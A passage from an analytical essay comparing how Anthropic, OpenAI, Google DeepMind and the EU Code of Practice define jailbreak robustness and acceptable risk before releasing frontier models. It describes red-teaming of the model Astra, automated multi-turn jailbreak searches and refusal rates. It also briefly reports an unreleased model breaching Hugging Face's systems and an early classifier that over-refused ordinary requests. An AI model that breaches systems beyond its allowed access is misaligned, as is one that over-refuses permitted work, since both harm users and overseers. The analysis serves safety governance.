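The recommendations become binding in at least one situation. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

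### Who judges whether the argument is strong?

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total risk is small.

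An outside review is required only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases.

Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in this arrangement, which is that one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Until they do, each company decides for itself whether it has made "a strong argument".

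### OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) plays the same role as Anthropic's policy. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High capability level, it must have "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help with making known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give.

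This version dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, was approaching the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI still applied the 2025 definitions and the "sufficiently minimize" test when it released Astra in September.

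OpenAI gives examples of claims a developer might make about its safeguards. One is that malicious users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, partly because the model is robust to jailbreaks. Another is that monitoring will catch these users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm", and a third is that the people with access are trustworthy. The monitoring claim allows for successful jailbreaks, much as Anthropic's remediation criterion did.

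OpenAI also has to choose a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. This is closer to a pass mark than anything in Anthropic's policy, but the framework does not specify the thresholds. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and said it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

OpenAI also uses more than one baseline. It compares a model's capabilities with the tools of 2021, but its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, also considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk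 and announce the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the competitor.

The advisory group recommends whether to deploy a model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### How OpenAI treated jailbreaks of Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for hacking. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the release, says the company's safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious actors from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems.

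According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, so the aim is to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find one. OpenAI is thus about as clear as Anthropic was in 2025 that the requirement doesn't mean preventing every jailbreak. It doesn't specify how many hours that should take either.

Four private red-teaming companies tested Astra's safeguards before the release. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI first assessed whether a jailbreak unlocked behaviour that the safeguards were meant to block, then how much the jailbreak weakened the model. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

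This is encouraging, but finding no jailbreaks that met the criteria is a weaker result than finding no jailbreaks at all. OpenAI also did not report how many hours the companies worked. It judged the severity of hacking jailbreaks with a benchmark in which the model builds exploits for known vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that helped an attacker find new vulnerabilities, but not exploit them, might score low.

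OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and then released the model. It had responded in much the same way to the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. In both cases, OpenAI treated a jailbreak as a fault to repair before release rather than as proof that the model was unfit to release.

One of OpenAI's measurements comes unusually close to the ordinary meaning of "persistent attempts". Automated attackers adapt over several exchanges, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the model would withstand ten attempts about 90 per cent of the time, but 100 attempts only about 37 per cent of the time. A developer could turn this measurement into a standard by specifying the number of attempts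 and the required success rate. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than earlier models, but it tested the model without the classifiers that protect it in use.

According to the system card, one part of the automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip, not counting the computing power the attacking models used. The search also had access to Astra's private reasoning and to OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so an outside attacker would probably need more effort to find the same jailbreaks.

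### Why OpenAI accepted the remaining risk

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's reasoning closely resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI expects "persistent probing" for dual-use content by attackers, but it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction", a phrase that raises the same doubt as Anthropic's "significant obstacles".

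SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards, which refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. About one in six of these requests still got through, though some of the answers may have been fairly harmless. The system also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent, down from 99 per cent.

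For hacking, OpenAI cited better refusals, stricter treatment of high-risk accounts and limits on who could use Astra for advanced security work. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not say what level of risk would have been too high. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI would still have released Astra with a refusal rate of, say, 80 per cent.

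OpenAI addressed one objection to focusing on universal jailbreaks, that an attacker may need help with only one step. It gives priority to widely reusable attacks, but its threat model for hacking also includes narrow failures that enable "a consequential step" towards severe harm. The threat model also covers repeated attempts, work split across several accounts and the theft of trusted users' identities.

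It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its framework for Critical models. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and held back some large training runs, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in the same post that described the necessary safeguards. Its compliance depends on whether the duty to halt begins when OpenAI suspects that a model is Critical or when it confirms the rating.

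### Google DeepMind: an "acceptable level" of risk

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 April 2026. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. The misuse risks it covers are CBRN weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation.

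Google DeepMind (2025) set out its release test when it introduced the second version of the framework. The company prepares a safety case showing how severe risks "have been minimised to an acceptable level", and the model becomes generally available only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews and approves the case. The company keeps reviewing the safeguards and the safety case after release. With the third version, Google DeepMind (2025) added that its risk assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

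A safety case is a better starting point than a list of protections because it has to connect the evidence to a conclusion about risk. But "acceptable" is an even vaguer standard for that conclusion than Anthropic's "significantly more likely", which at least refers to an increase in likelihood.

FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs about $278. The release test sets no minimum cost or effort, so it doesn't settle whether that leaves an acceptable level of risk. Someone could argue that $278 is far too cheap. Google could answer that the jailbreaks don't provide enough dangerous help to matter, or that it would catch the people using them. The answer depends on the safety case, and Zach Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards.

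### The EU: criteria the developer sets and a regulator can examine

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure and gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure.

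Under the Code, each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The developer may go ahead only if the model meets those criteria, and it must report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Two companies could set different limits for the same risk and both follow the Code, provided the AI Office accepts their justifications.

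Companies can largely reuse their existing policies to comply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's frontier AI law. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic believes the voluntary policies, including its own, helped shape these rules. If so, that may explain why the Code shares their main weakness, the lack of a common pass mark.

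The important difference is that the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have used the phrase "robust to persistent attempts" to do any of this.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Attacker assumed | Effort assumed | What counts as failure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anyone with realistic access and resources | "Persistent attempts", with no amount | Realistic attackers could consistently get seriously dangerous help, or repairs come too late | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
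| Anthropic's recommendation to the industry, known weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Whatever it takes to bypass the safeguards "reliably, sustainably" | These people become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Each developer for now, ideally third parties |
| Anthropic's own plan, known weapons | "Continually adaptive attackers" | No amount, but the first classifiers set a minimum | Protections become weaker than the ASL-3 protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
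| OpenAI, High level in biology and chemistry | Novices making known weapons | No amount, but "considerable time and effort" in Astra's system card | Safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the Critical Capability Level | No amount in the release test | Severe risks remain above "an acceptable level" | A corporate governance body |
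| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors in general | "Adversarial pressure", with no amount | The risk does not meet the developer's own criteria | The developer, supervised by the AI Office |

The texts are most similar in when they require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds as a shared element. The texts also all allow safeguards to be good enough without being perfect, though they describe "good enough" differently. In each case the developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards meet the standard, and outside the EU it usually makes the final decision as well.

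Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones is the easiest for outsiders to check, because testers could attack both systems under the same conditions and see which takes longer to break. They would need Anthropic to give them access to the old classifiers and to specify which version counts as the first. That is presumably the version released with Claude Opus 4, not the earlier prototype, which refused too many ordinary requests to be usable.

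This promise is easy to check because it only requires the new classifiers to be as good as the old ones. It leaves open the hardest question, which is whether either set is good enough for the model it protects. OpenAI could do better with little extra work, since its framework already requires it to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. If it published those thresholds before testing a model, outsiders could judge whether the safeguards passed and whether the thresholds were high enough.
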